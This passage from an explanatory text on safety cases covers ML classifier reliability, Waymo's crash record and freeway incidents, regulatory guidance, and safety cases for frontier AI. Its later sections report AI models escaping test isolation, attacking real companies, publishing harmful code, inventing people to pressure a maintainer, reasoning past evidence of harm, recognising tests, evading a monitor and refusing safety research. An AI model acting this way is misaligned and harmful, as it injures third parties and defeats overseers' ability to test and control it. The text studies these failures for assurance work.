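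Researchers could more easily test whether safety cases help reviewers. They could take a real system, plant known errors in its safety evidence, and give some reviewers a structured argument and others the same evidence in a conventional report. Comparing the share of planted errors that each group found would directly measure the benefit. The experiment would not show whether reviewers speak up when their employer wants the system approved. It would also miss failures like those of the Nimrod's reviewers, which occurred before they reached the argument.

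## Machine-learned components in vehicles, aircraft and reactors

A driverless car recognises pedestrians with software that engineers train on labelled images. A program adjusts millions of numbers in the software until it labels most of the images correctly, so no engineer writes the software line by line. A safety case can include such a component, but the component makes almost every step harder.

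Hazard analysts usually compare what a component does with its specification. Nobody can specify in terms of pixels what a pedestrian looks like, so a reviewer has only training images and test results to inspect. Failures depend on the input, and a change too small for a person to see can turn a correct label into a wrong one. The surroundings change as cities dig up roads and new kinds of vehicle appear. Developers also retrain the software often, and tests of one version are only partial evidence about the next.

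### A failure probability for each cell

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, propose a way to estimate how often a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, will be wrong in use. They demonstrate it on a puzzle posed by Siemens Mobility, in which a classifier has to sort points in a square into two classes. The points could stand for red and green traffic lights.

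The method has four steps:

1. Divide the possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should get the same label. Dong and colleagues estimated from the data that sides of 0.004 would be small enough, which gave 250 × 250 cells.
2. Estimate the operational profile from operating data, as the share of inputs that fall into each cell.
3. Feed the classifier random inputs from each cell and count the wrong answers.
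4. Multiply each cell's failure probability by its share of use, and add up the results.

The third step requires a correct label for every cell. If the data in a cell all have the same label, the method uses that label. If the labels conflict, the method counts the whole cell as wrong. A cell without data gets the label the classifier gives most often.

A hypothetical detector of red lights, with only three very large cells, shows how the weighting works.

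| Conditions | Share of red lights | Chance of missing one | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary daylight | 80% | 0.0001 | 0.00008 |
| Night | 18% | 0.001 | 0.00018 |
| Low sun behind the light | 2% | 0.05 | 0.00100 |
| All | 100% | | 0.00126 |

The 2% of red lights with low sun behind them account for 79% of the misses. If the operator moves the cars to a city where 6% of red lights have low sun behind them, the overall miss rate rises to 0.0033 with the same software.

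### From the target to the detector

Dong and colleagues work down from the whole system to find out whether 0.00126 is good enough. They carry out a HAZOP, link each cause to its consequences in a chain of events, and combine the chains in a fault tree. They then use the tree to divide the tolerable risk among the components.

Suppose a car may fail to stop for at most one red light in 100,000. A second system, which brakes for crossing traffic, fails one time in 100, so the red-light detector may miss at most one light in 1,000. Its current miss rate is slightly above that limit. If engineers halve its failures in low sun, its overall miss rate drops to 0.76 in 1,000, which meets the target.

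The car may still miss its own target, because low sun could also dazzle the second system's camera. If that system fails one time in ten in low sun, the car runs about one red light in 19,000. The fault tree's assumption that the two failures were independent was wrong, as in the gas tank example at the start.

Dong and colleagues applied the whole procedure to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and cables. One hazard was that the vehicle could misidentify an object and come too close to it. The remedies included acoustic guidance and keeping the greatest safe distance when the classifier is unsure. They suggest setting the vehicle's overall target by comparison with human divers and remote operators, but warn that records of their performance may be lacking. The classifier's target is allocated from the overall target, so it cannot be set without one.

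### A result that disagrees with the test

For the Siemens puzzle, the method estimated a failure probability of 0.0049, but the classifier's error rate on unseen test data was 0.018, nearly four times as high. For another artificial dataset, the estimate was 0.0083 and the test error rate was 0.080.

Dong and colleagues attribute the gap between the test error and the estimate to the classifier's robustness, meaning that small changes to an input seldom change its answer. But the method assumes that the data represent real use. If the test data do too, both figures measure the same quantity and should differ only by chance. A likely reason for the gap is the treatment of empty cells. Where the classifier is consistently wrong, its own majority vote makes its answers look right. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the voting rule is a strong assumption if such regions exist, and suggest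 paying people to label more examples. Until someone explains the gap, a reviewer should use the higher figure.

The stated uncertainty also looks too small. The 97.5% upper bound for the puzzle is 0.004899, barely above the estimate of 0.004891. That bound follows from the paper's formula only if the figures it lists as variances are really standard deviations. If they are variances, the bound is about 0.009. Both calculations assume that errors in different cells are independent and so mostly cancel out, but an error in the voting rule or the operational profile would affect thousands of cells in the same direction.

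Photographs raise another difficulty, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Each image from the underwater vehicle contains 196,608 values. Dong and colleagues compressed each image to eight values to estimate the operational profile, then tested a random sample of small regions around real images. These steps make the calculation feasible but leave out situations that nobody has photographed.

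The method is more useful for comparing versions of a classifier. In a trial with a small ground robot that recognised traffic signs, engineers trained one version on deliberately distorted images to make it more robust. Its average precision on ordinary test images fell from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the assessment indicated that the extra robustness might not make up for the loss.

### Uncertain profiles and single failures

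Later work has addressed some of these weaknesses. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) assesses groups of language-model agents. It keeps the division into cells but treats the operational profile as uncertain, using a set of priors instead of a single one, much like the robust analysis of the two-train plant.

For the red light detector, suppose the operator has logged only 50 red lights, of which 40 were in daylight, nine at night and one in low sun. If the priors together carry the weight of two observations, the share of low sun could be from 1.9% to 5.8%, and the detector's failure probability then lies between 0.0012 and 0.0031. This range reflects only the choice of prior and doesn't account for the possibility that a sample of 50 is unrepresentative by chance.

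*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) criticises reliability methods that start from data and trained models without deriving requirements from the system's safety objectives. It also questions an earlier calculation, which allowed a component to miss an object in up to 19% of single images because the system combines several detections before it acts. An object that is hard to see in one image is usually hard to see in the next, so the chance of missing it in ten images in a row could be close to 19%, rather than the roughly six in 100 million expected if misses were independent.

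Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that detects unsafe driving and fails once after passing enough clean tests to give a cautious assessor 95% confidence. A finite number of further clean tests can restore that confidence if the assessor's method distinguishes false alarms from missed dangers, but no number can if it does not. An operator therefore has to record which kind of failure occurred.

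All these methods also need someone to decide what counts as a failure. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) notes that users may have different requirements, so an assessment has to state the intended use along with the definition of failure. A shutdown program's specification defines failure. But if a self-driving car stops in traffic because its software is too uncertain to proceed, passengers, other drivers and the fire service may disagree about whether it has failed.

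### Waymo's safety case and crash record

Driverless cars have a long operating record with no human driver present to correct a learned component's mistakes. Waymo, owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. About a third of those miles were in Phoenix, and most of the rest were in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles.

The top claim of Waymo's safety case is that the system poses no unreasonable risk. To support it, the company divides hazards into groups, sets acceptance criteria and tests each new software or hardware configuration against them. The tests cover the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and how Waymo runs the service. The public summary gives no numerical values for the criteria, so outsiders can follow the structure of the argument but can't check whether the limits are strict enough.

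Crash records provide a check after release. Waymo compares its crash record with an estimate of the crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

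The first row corresponds to about 180 injury crashes where about 1,020 were expected. The reduction was greatest at intersections, with 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. It was much smaller for rear-end collisions, with 88 against an expected 169. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

### The human benchmark

The benchmark comes from police records of crashes and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Analysts have to make several adjustments before the comparison is fair.

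The police never hear of many minor crashes, but Waymo has to report any crash in which someone alleges an injury. The US road safety regulator estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human rate to allow for them. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

Location matters more, since the human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, and crash rates also vary within each city. Waymo therefore weights the human rate for each area by the share of its own miles driven there. This is the same calculation as for the red light detector, with parts of a city as the cells. The weighting does not adjust for time of day, because the human mileage figures are yearly averages. None of the cities gets much snow, so the results provide little evidence about driving in it.

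The average human driver is also a lenient standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. If sober, attentive drivers had half the average crash rate, Waymo would still have 64% fewer injury crashes than they do. Waymo compares its cars with such a driver in simulations, but nobody knows how many miles attentive people drive, so it can't calculate their crash rate on the road.

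Waymo has an interest in the result, but it publishes the underlying data. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles by Waymo staff Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, describes the method. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety study* reports that an outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over about 50 million miles. Together, these studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average drivers on the same city streets.

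The crash record is weaker evidence about the next software version. It combines many releases because splitting it by release would leave too few crashes for each, so a steady average could hide one bad release among several good ones.

### Why fatal crashes need more miles

Waymo includes deaths in its category of serious injuries but does not report them separately, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. If human drivers on these streets are involved in one fatal crash per 100 million miles, an equally dangerous fleet would average 2.7 fatal crashes over 271 million miles and have a 7% chance of having none. Even a record of no fatal crashes over that distance would therefore fall just short of the usual 5% standard for statistical significance.

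A fleet with 80% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers would probably still have one before long. Over 630 million miles, more than twice the distance Waymo had driven by June, it would average about 1.3 fatal crashes, compared with 6.3 for human drivers. It would then have about a seven in eight chance of showing a statistically significant improvement.

Waymo also cites simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it took the place of the other driver. The simulations don't require hundreds of millions of miles of driving, but they only include crashes that humans had, and a machine-learned driver may also fail in ways that people seldom do.

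### The freeway pause

In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, Waymo describes six occasions in April 2026 when its cars drove past closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix. The company restricted freeway driving until it had introduced better procedures for closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software had failed to recognise the zone or had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

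Waymo stopped freeway driving again and recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles. The new version was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down under uncertainty. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June.

The problem recurred when three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Potter adds in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that another car tried to pass police vehicles holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the repeated entries an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo then paused freeway rides in the rest of the country. The California restriction remains until the company shows it has corrected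 the problem.

The crash comparison could not have revealed this because it covers only surface streets. Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison there. The company said no collisions or injuries resulted, according to Fortune, so the entries would not have appeared even in a crash count that included freeways. A few crashes would hardly have changed the average. If each of the 16 entries had carried a 2% chance of an injury crash, they would have added 0.3 expected crashes to a record with about 840 fewer than the benchmark. But the danger would have fallen mostly on road workers, who gain little from safer intersections elsewhere.

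These entries are accident precursors, and they also resemble common-cause failures. Human drivers who misread a row of cones mostly do so independently. Waymo's cars share their software, so a layout that causes an error in one car is likely to cause it in others. The large fleet gathers experience quickly, but it can also repeat errors quickly, as when seven cars made the same kind of mistake in one day.

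Waymo did respond to the early warnings, unlike the organisations responsible for the Nimrod. Its April measures dealt largely with known closures, while the June recall changed how the software recognises and ranks hazards. Neither prevented the November entries, which may have had a different cause from those in May. A plausible explanation and a software update had not established that the cars could handle freeway construction. Waymo needed evidence specific to that situation, such as a long series of varied closures handled safely, including some unlike those that had caused trouble before.

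### Performance indicators and the UN rules

UL 4600, a safety case standard for autonomous vehicles that the American organisation Underwriters Laboratories first issued in 2020, calls for developers to attach safety performance indicators to the claims in their safety case. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and a result beyond the threshold means that the claim may be false, even if nobody has been hurt. Developers choose the thresholds themselves, and the standard does not set a crash rate that vehicles must meet.

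A developer might claim that its cars enter a lane closed for freeway construction at most once for every 10,000 closures they meet. If that is true, a fleet that meets 2,000 closures a month should average at most 0.2 wrong entries a month, and the chance of two or more in a month is at most about 2%. Two in a month would therefore be a reasonable trigger for reopening the claim. The developer should count each closure once, however many cars drive into it, because the cars' errors are not independent. It could also track how often cars notice a closure late or ask a remote worker for help, which would give an earlier warning.

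Indicators cover only the claims that someone thought to include in the safety case. A developer whose case omitted police officers holding back traffic would have no indicator for that situation. Developers therefore also need a way to investigate surprises that no indicator covers.

The United Nations has adopted a similar approach. On 24 June 2026, its forum for vehicle rules approved a regulation for fully driverless systems, the first international one according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must run a safety management system, write a safety case, test their vehicles and report how the vehicles perform in service. Testing combines simulation, test tracks and public roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the companion technical regulation.

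The forum approved a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation. Under the United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July, the UN Regulation takes effect on a set date in member countries that have not objected or opted out. Each country has to put the Global Technical Regulation into its own law. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the draft's approach as one of safety assurance.

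Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the January draft required a vehicle to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. That standard is higher than the average driver in Waymo's comparison, but harder to measure, because no official statistics give the crash rate of careful drivers. GlobalAutoRegs quotes Japan's representative as saying that the rules rely more on the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This approach suits a technology that changes every few months, but national authorities need staff who can find the flaws in a long technical argument, which the Nimrod's reviewers failed to do.

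### What aviation and nuclear regulators accept

Aviation regulators, by contrast, normally don't assign software a failure probability. Instead, developers must complete a process that is stricter when a failure could do more harm. This doesn't work for learned software, because much of the process consists of tracing each line of code to a written requirement. Existing performance standards for aircraft functions don't solve the problem because, as *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* notes, they do not consider machine learning.

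The European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed a substitute, learning assurance, in a concept paper whose second edition appeared in 2024. Applicants must define the conditions in which the component will work, show that their data cover those conditions, and quantify how far performance in service could differ from performance in tests. The paper covers models that developers train in advance, not ones that keep learning in flight. The agency also expected to restrict learned components in functions that need the two strictest levels of assurance, where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous.

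The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap on AI also distinguishes software that has finished learning from software that continues to learn. It favours starting with low-risk uses and building on experience. Neither document gives applicants a ready way to claim the required rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for catastrophic failures. The European paper does let applicants use measured performance in the safety assessment, which is not usually allowed for aviation software.

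Nuclear regulators have been more cautious about putting numbers on AI reliability. In 2024, the regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States published joint principles for AI in nuclear applications. The regulators advise judging each use by the consequences of a failure and by how much autonomy the AI has, and designing the surrounding system so that an AI error cannot lead to an unsafe condition. The principles do not give an accepted method for calculating a learned component's failure probability, so a plant operator who wants to use such a figure in a risk model would have to justify it case by case.

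| | What the guidance asks for | Place of a reliability figure |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Safety case with indicators for its claims | Developer chooses and defends the thresholds |
| UN driving rules | Safety case, testing and monitoring | No single crash rate decides approval |
| European aviation guidance | Evidence on data, training and performance | Measured performance supports the assessment, with limits on critical uses |
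| Joint nuclear principles | Containment of AI errors by the rest of the system | No accepted method for deriving one |

The caution makes sense because the testing time depends on the reliability required. A red light detector that has to work 999 times in 1,000 can pass a realistic test in a few weeks. A component whose failure could destroy an aircraft would need hundreds of thousands of years of testing, like any other software in that role, and would probably be retrained long before the testing finished.

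An operator can often avoid the problem by measuring the performance of the larger system rather than the learned component. Suppose the two-train plant installs a learned program that monitors the sound of the pumps and warns of worn bearings. The safety case doesn't need to state how often the program is right. Staff continue to test both trains every month, and if the warnings help, the trains will fail less often and the updated estimate will fall. The operator must still ensure the program can't do harm, for instance by forbidding staff to skip an overhaul because the program has raised no alarm.

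## General-purpose AI models

Unlike a red-light detector, which has one task, a general-purpose AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. A safety case normally requires the developer to list the conditions of use in advance, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't do this because users choose what it does. The model could also cause a wider range of harm. It might help a user make a biological weapon, or it might pursue a goal its developer never intended (misalignment).

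### From proposals to published cases

The first detailed proposals for safety cases for the most capable models, known as frontier models, date from 2024. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, sorted the possible arguments into four groups:

- inability: the model could not cause a catastrophe;
- control: safeguards around the model would prevent one;
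- trustworthiness: the model could cause a catastrophe but would not;
- deference: credible AI advisers judge that a much more powerful model is safe.

As models become more capable, developers can no longer argue that a model is safe because it is unable to cause harm. They then have to rely on how the model behaves, which is harder to test than what it can do.

Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, argue that a safety case can cover a widespread release in which many people use the model in open-ended ways, as well as a single use. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, doubt that this works in practice. They think people will define the context more narrowly than the model's real use to keep the argument manageable, and so leave out some of the risk.

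Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has since published several reports that work much like safety cases. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a trial run, concluded that the company's models carried a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic then published a *Risk Report* in February 2026 and another in August.

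The UK government's AI Security Institute tests other organisations' models, and its results can serve as evidence in a safety case. In one set of tests, four models worked as coding assistants in an AI lab, and the institute found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. However, two of the models often refused the work, and both could distinguish a test from real use when asked.

### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

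The top claim of the August report's section on misalignment is that the risk of catastrophic harm is low. Anthropic had called it very low in February, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes. Anthropic supports the new rating with eight claims, of which these carry most of the argument:

- Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose without anyone noticing.
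- The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about would do little expected harm.
- It is very unlikely that a model has severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that nobody has noticed.
- Unnoticed misalignment that appears only in certain situations would do little expected harm.
- Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment that is known or appears only in certain situations.

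Anthropic offers four kinds of evidence for the claim that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, an examination of how it trained the current models, and tests of the models themselves. It considers each grounds for thinking hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support "very unlikely" only if no single mistake would undermine all four.

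The claim about covert capabilities is the weakest step, because so much else depends on it. A model that could deceive its overseers might pass the alignment tests and also get past the safeguards. Anthropic states its judgements in words, but invented numbers can show the effect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has strong covert capabilities. Without them, the chance of severe hidden misalignment is 1%, and safeguards fail one time in ten. With them, the figures are 10% and 80%. The chance that the model is misaligned and the safeguards fail is then

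0.9 × 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.0089

About 90% of that comes from the case where the model has covert capabilities. An analyst who multiplied the average chance of misalignment (1.9%) by the average chance of failed safeguards (17%) would get 0.0032, about a third of the right answer. This is the same mistake as with the gas tank's two valves.

Tests provide only limited support for this claim, because a model that hides its abilities well would score as badly as one that has none. In the report's limitations, Anthropic says that models may have stronger covert capabilities and may recognise tests more often than it believes.

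### What outside reviewers found

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's reports since its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In May 2026 it examined the February report's argument that Claude models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of model use, and had counted one missing answer as negative. METR still agreed with the conclusion, largely because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

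The August report raised a similar question about the speed of AI research. If AI helps to build its successors, models could improve faster than people can check them. Anthropic's safety policy therefore includes a threshold for the rate of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold as applying when progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

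Anthropic publicly acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the factor below 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

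In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models carried little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. An estimate of 1.97 doesn't show that the true figure is below 2, and according to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In the same week, Anthropic wrote in its share-offering filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra notes.

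METR could make this criticism because it had read the private version, but readers have to take much of METR's own work on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that it could help other developers move faster. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR did a lighter review of the misalignment section, using only the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of that review but made no redactions. Anthropic also had Claude review that section. Claude may well find errors in an argument, but it isn't an independent judge of models that the same company trained.

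### Adapting probabilistic risk assessment

A conventional risk model combines the failure rates of a system's parts. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and that a capable model may fail in ways that nobody included in the event tree. They keep the scenarios from probabilistic risk assessment but replace failure records with structured judgement.

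Assessors work through a list of the model's capabilities, areas of knowledge and means of acting, such as internet access. For each one, they ask how the model could cause harm, whether by doing something well or by doing it badly. They then trace a path from the model to the people it could harm. In one example, a model's diagnoses are slightly worse for one group of patients. The small errors add up, other hospitals adopt similar models with the same bias, and medical practice comes to depend on these models, until the health of the whole group is worse.

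Assessors rate each scenario's severity on a six-level scale, from marginal harm to global catastrophe, and place its likelihood in a broad band. They record their evidence and assumptions, and a spreadsheet combines the results into a report card. If team members disagree widely, they compare their reasoning and revise their estimates. The procedure favours the highest reasonable estimate to avoid understating the risk.

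Broad bands represent the uncertainty here better than exact probabilities, but the uncertainty grows with each step. If a path has three steps and assessors put the probability of each between 1% and 10%, the probability of the whole path is between one in a million and one in 1,000. If errors in the three estimates are independent, they partly cancel out, and 90% of the results fall within a range whose top is about 46 times its bottom. The errors don't cancel out if the assessors are too optimistic or too pessimistic throughout. Choosing the top of the band at every step gives a result about 32 times higher than choosing the geometric midpoint.

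When Wisakanto and colleagues described the spreadsheet, it was an early version in its first user tests, so its accuracy is unknown. Discussion will bring a team's estimates closer together whether or not the estimates are right. Having two teams assess the same model separately, as in the ammonia exercise, would be a better check than agreement within one team.

### A calculation from expert judgement

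METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how uncertain expert estimates can be. Most of METR's team judged that, by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. An index of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

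Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, used the result to estimate how much AI must be speeding up the researchers. Models improve through better software and more computing power for training. If computing power grows no faster than before, software progress has to speed up by more than overall progress does. Cotra estimates that for overall progress to be twice as fast, software progress must be 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which implies that software had supplied between half and two-thirds of earlier progress. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If this matters as much as their labour, effective labour has to rise by the square of the increase in software progress.

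The table applies the same arithmetic to the whole range that METR's team considered plausible, assuming that AI causes all of the acceleration.

| Overall acceleration | Increase in software progress | Increase in effective labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.45 to 1.6 times | 2 to 3 times |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6 to 9 times |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times |

Slightly more than twofold uncertainty in the input produces about twelvefold uncertainty in the result. The result also depends on the model's structure. If computing power counted for twice as much as labour, the middle row would be 16 to 27 times.

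Cotra's own estimate is about 10 times, after allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. In informal emoji polls, Anthropic's staff put the effect on their own work at about 12 times, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The two figures are close, but both are too rough for the similarity to mean much.

The calculation is also far from a risk estimate. An analyst would still need the probabilities that faster research leads to a dangerous model, that tests miss the danger, and that safeguards fail. No failure records exist for any of these events.

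### Tests that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, developers and AISI disclosed that models had acted against real organisations during cybersecurity tests. These are accident precursors.

OpenAI reported on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. The models had reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic then searched its own records and announced three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth in August.

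In all four cases, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration left the tests, which an outside partner had built, connected to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts and stopped when it realised that they were real.

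Anthropic at first described these as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In a later assessment, it withdrew that explanation and found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue (biased reasoning) and had pursued their tasks despite possible harm (recklessness). Anthropic had seen milder forms of both before, but its pre-release tests had not revealed anything this severe. The models had neither tried to hide what they did nor pursued any goal beyond the task.

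AISI's case was different because AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI's investigation found no resulting harm.

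| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 |

The true failure rate for Mythos 5 in this exercise would be roughly between 10% and 35% if the runs were independent, but they were not, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. The other five models' 44 runs without a failure are also weak evidence, since they show only that the combined failure rate for those models is below about 7%.

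A nuclear analyst would treat the attempt on the software project as certain and ask how likely the remaining defence, a careful maintainer, was to fail. Nobody knows how often maintainers would approve such code. NASA's question about the mechanism is easier to answer. The failure involved both the models' behaviour and a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner about the internet connection. In AISI's case, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. A hazard analysis confined to one organisation could easily miss faults like these, which arise between organisations.

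### What else depends on isolation

To argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, a developer has to test it at full strength, usually with its safeguards off. This is safe only if the test environment contains the model, so every inability argument depends on isolation, and this dependence grows as models improve. OpenAI's case suggests that checking the configuration is not enough, because a capable model may break out of an environment its developer believed to be secure.

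Anthropic's August report also depends on isolation, since it lists the sandboxing of training and tests among the measures that block harm. Isolation affects test results as well as safety. A model that can reach the internet has tools the testers didn't intend it to have, so its score may not reflect what it can do without them.

An investigation can fail to catch such an assumption, as Anthropic's first search for incidents shows. The search covered about 141,000 records of tests in which the company believed a model could have reached the internet, but it missed the set of records that contained the fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million records of many kinds and found nothing else as serious.

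Other safeguards can be absent without anyone noticing. The Next Web reports that filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. A safety case that counts such filters as a barrier needs regular tests that they are running, as the two-train plant tests its pumps every month. To check isolation, testers can try to reach an outside address before each run and cancel the run if they succeed. AISI now plans to monitor its exercises as they happen and to require a reason for any internet access.

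### Replaying an incident

Investigators can come very close to repeating an incident involving an AI model with one detail changed, to see how much that detail mattered. They restore the record up to a chosen point, make the change and let the model continue, as many times as they like. This is not possible for the storm at Duane Arnold, which nobody can repeat with a clean strainer to see how much the debris mattered.

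Anthropic used this method to test whether its models had really believed they were in a simulation. Stronger hints that the systems were real made little difference to what Mythos 5 did; it acknowledged possible harm more often but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. The internal research model had stopped by itself in the actual incident but kept attacking in most replays, so its good behaviour may have been luck, which the incident alone could not have revealed.

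Anthropic also showed individual outputs from the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely than the original to conclude that the systems were real. When the researchers asked the model about possible harm, its answers were inconsistent, and it admitted harm more readily when they told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

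Replays also allow quick comparisons between versions. In Anthropic's reconstruction, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. About 15 runs of each version would usually be enough to detect a difference that large.

The improvement is hard to interpret because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in the replay. Anthropic is therefore cautious about how far the result applies to the real world. Against a real target, the newer models might hold back, or they might wrongly conclude that it was simulated, as the internal research model did at first.

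### Arguments about transfer

Test recognition is the most serious obstacle to using reliability methods on these models. A pump works the same way whether or not it is being inspected, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Out of 3,000 tests without a failure, only the other 300 provide evidence about its behaviour in use, and the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure probability rises from 0.1% to 1%. Developers can't calculate this bound if they don't know what share of tests the model recognises.

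Copies of a model also tend to fail together, as Waymo's cars did, because they differ only in their inputs. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in all four runs of one test. A second model used as a monitor may not be independent either. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. The filters on a released model, Claude Fable 5, however, would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth.

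An average failure rate is a poor measure of the risk from hostile users because they break the assumption that demands arrive at random. If a safeguard fails for one request in 10,000, an ordinary user may never see a failure, but someone who can try 10,000 different requests has about a 63% chance of finding one that gets through, which they can then reuse or share.

New versions arrive every few months, and only part of the evidence for one version applies to the next. A developer with enough computing power can repeat a whole series of tests for every version, which no rocket builder can do. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. At 20 hours each, 3,000 runs would take one copy of a model almost seven years, but a thousand copies could finish in two and a half days. Repeated testing can't establish the very low probabilities that matter for catastrophes,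 because showing a failure rate below one in a million would take the same thousand copies almost seven years.

The other advantage is a more complete record of events. Anthropic could read every step its models took and search 481 million records for similar events, whereas the Nimrod inquiry had to infer the cause of a fire from very little wreckage. The models' written reasoning is less reliable than the record of their actions, and Anthropic regrets having drawn strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from what it wrote.

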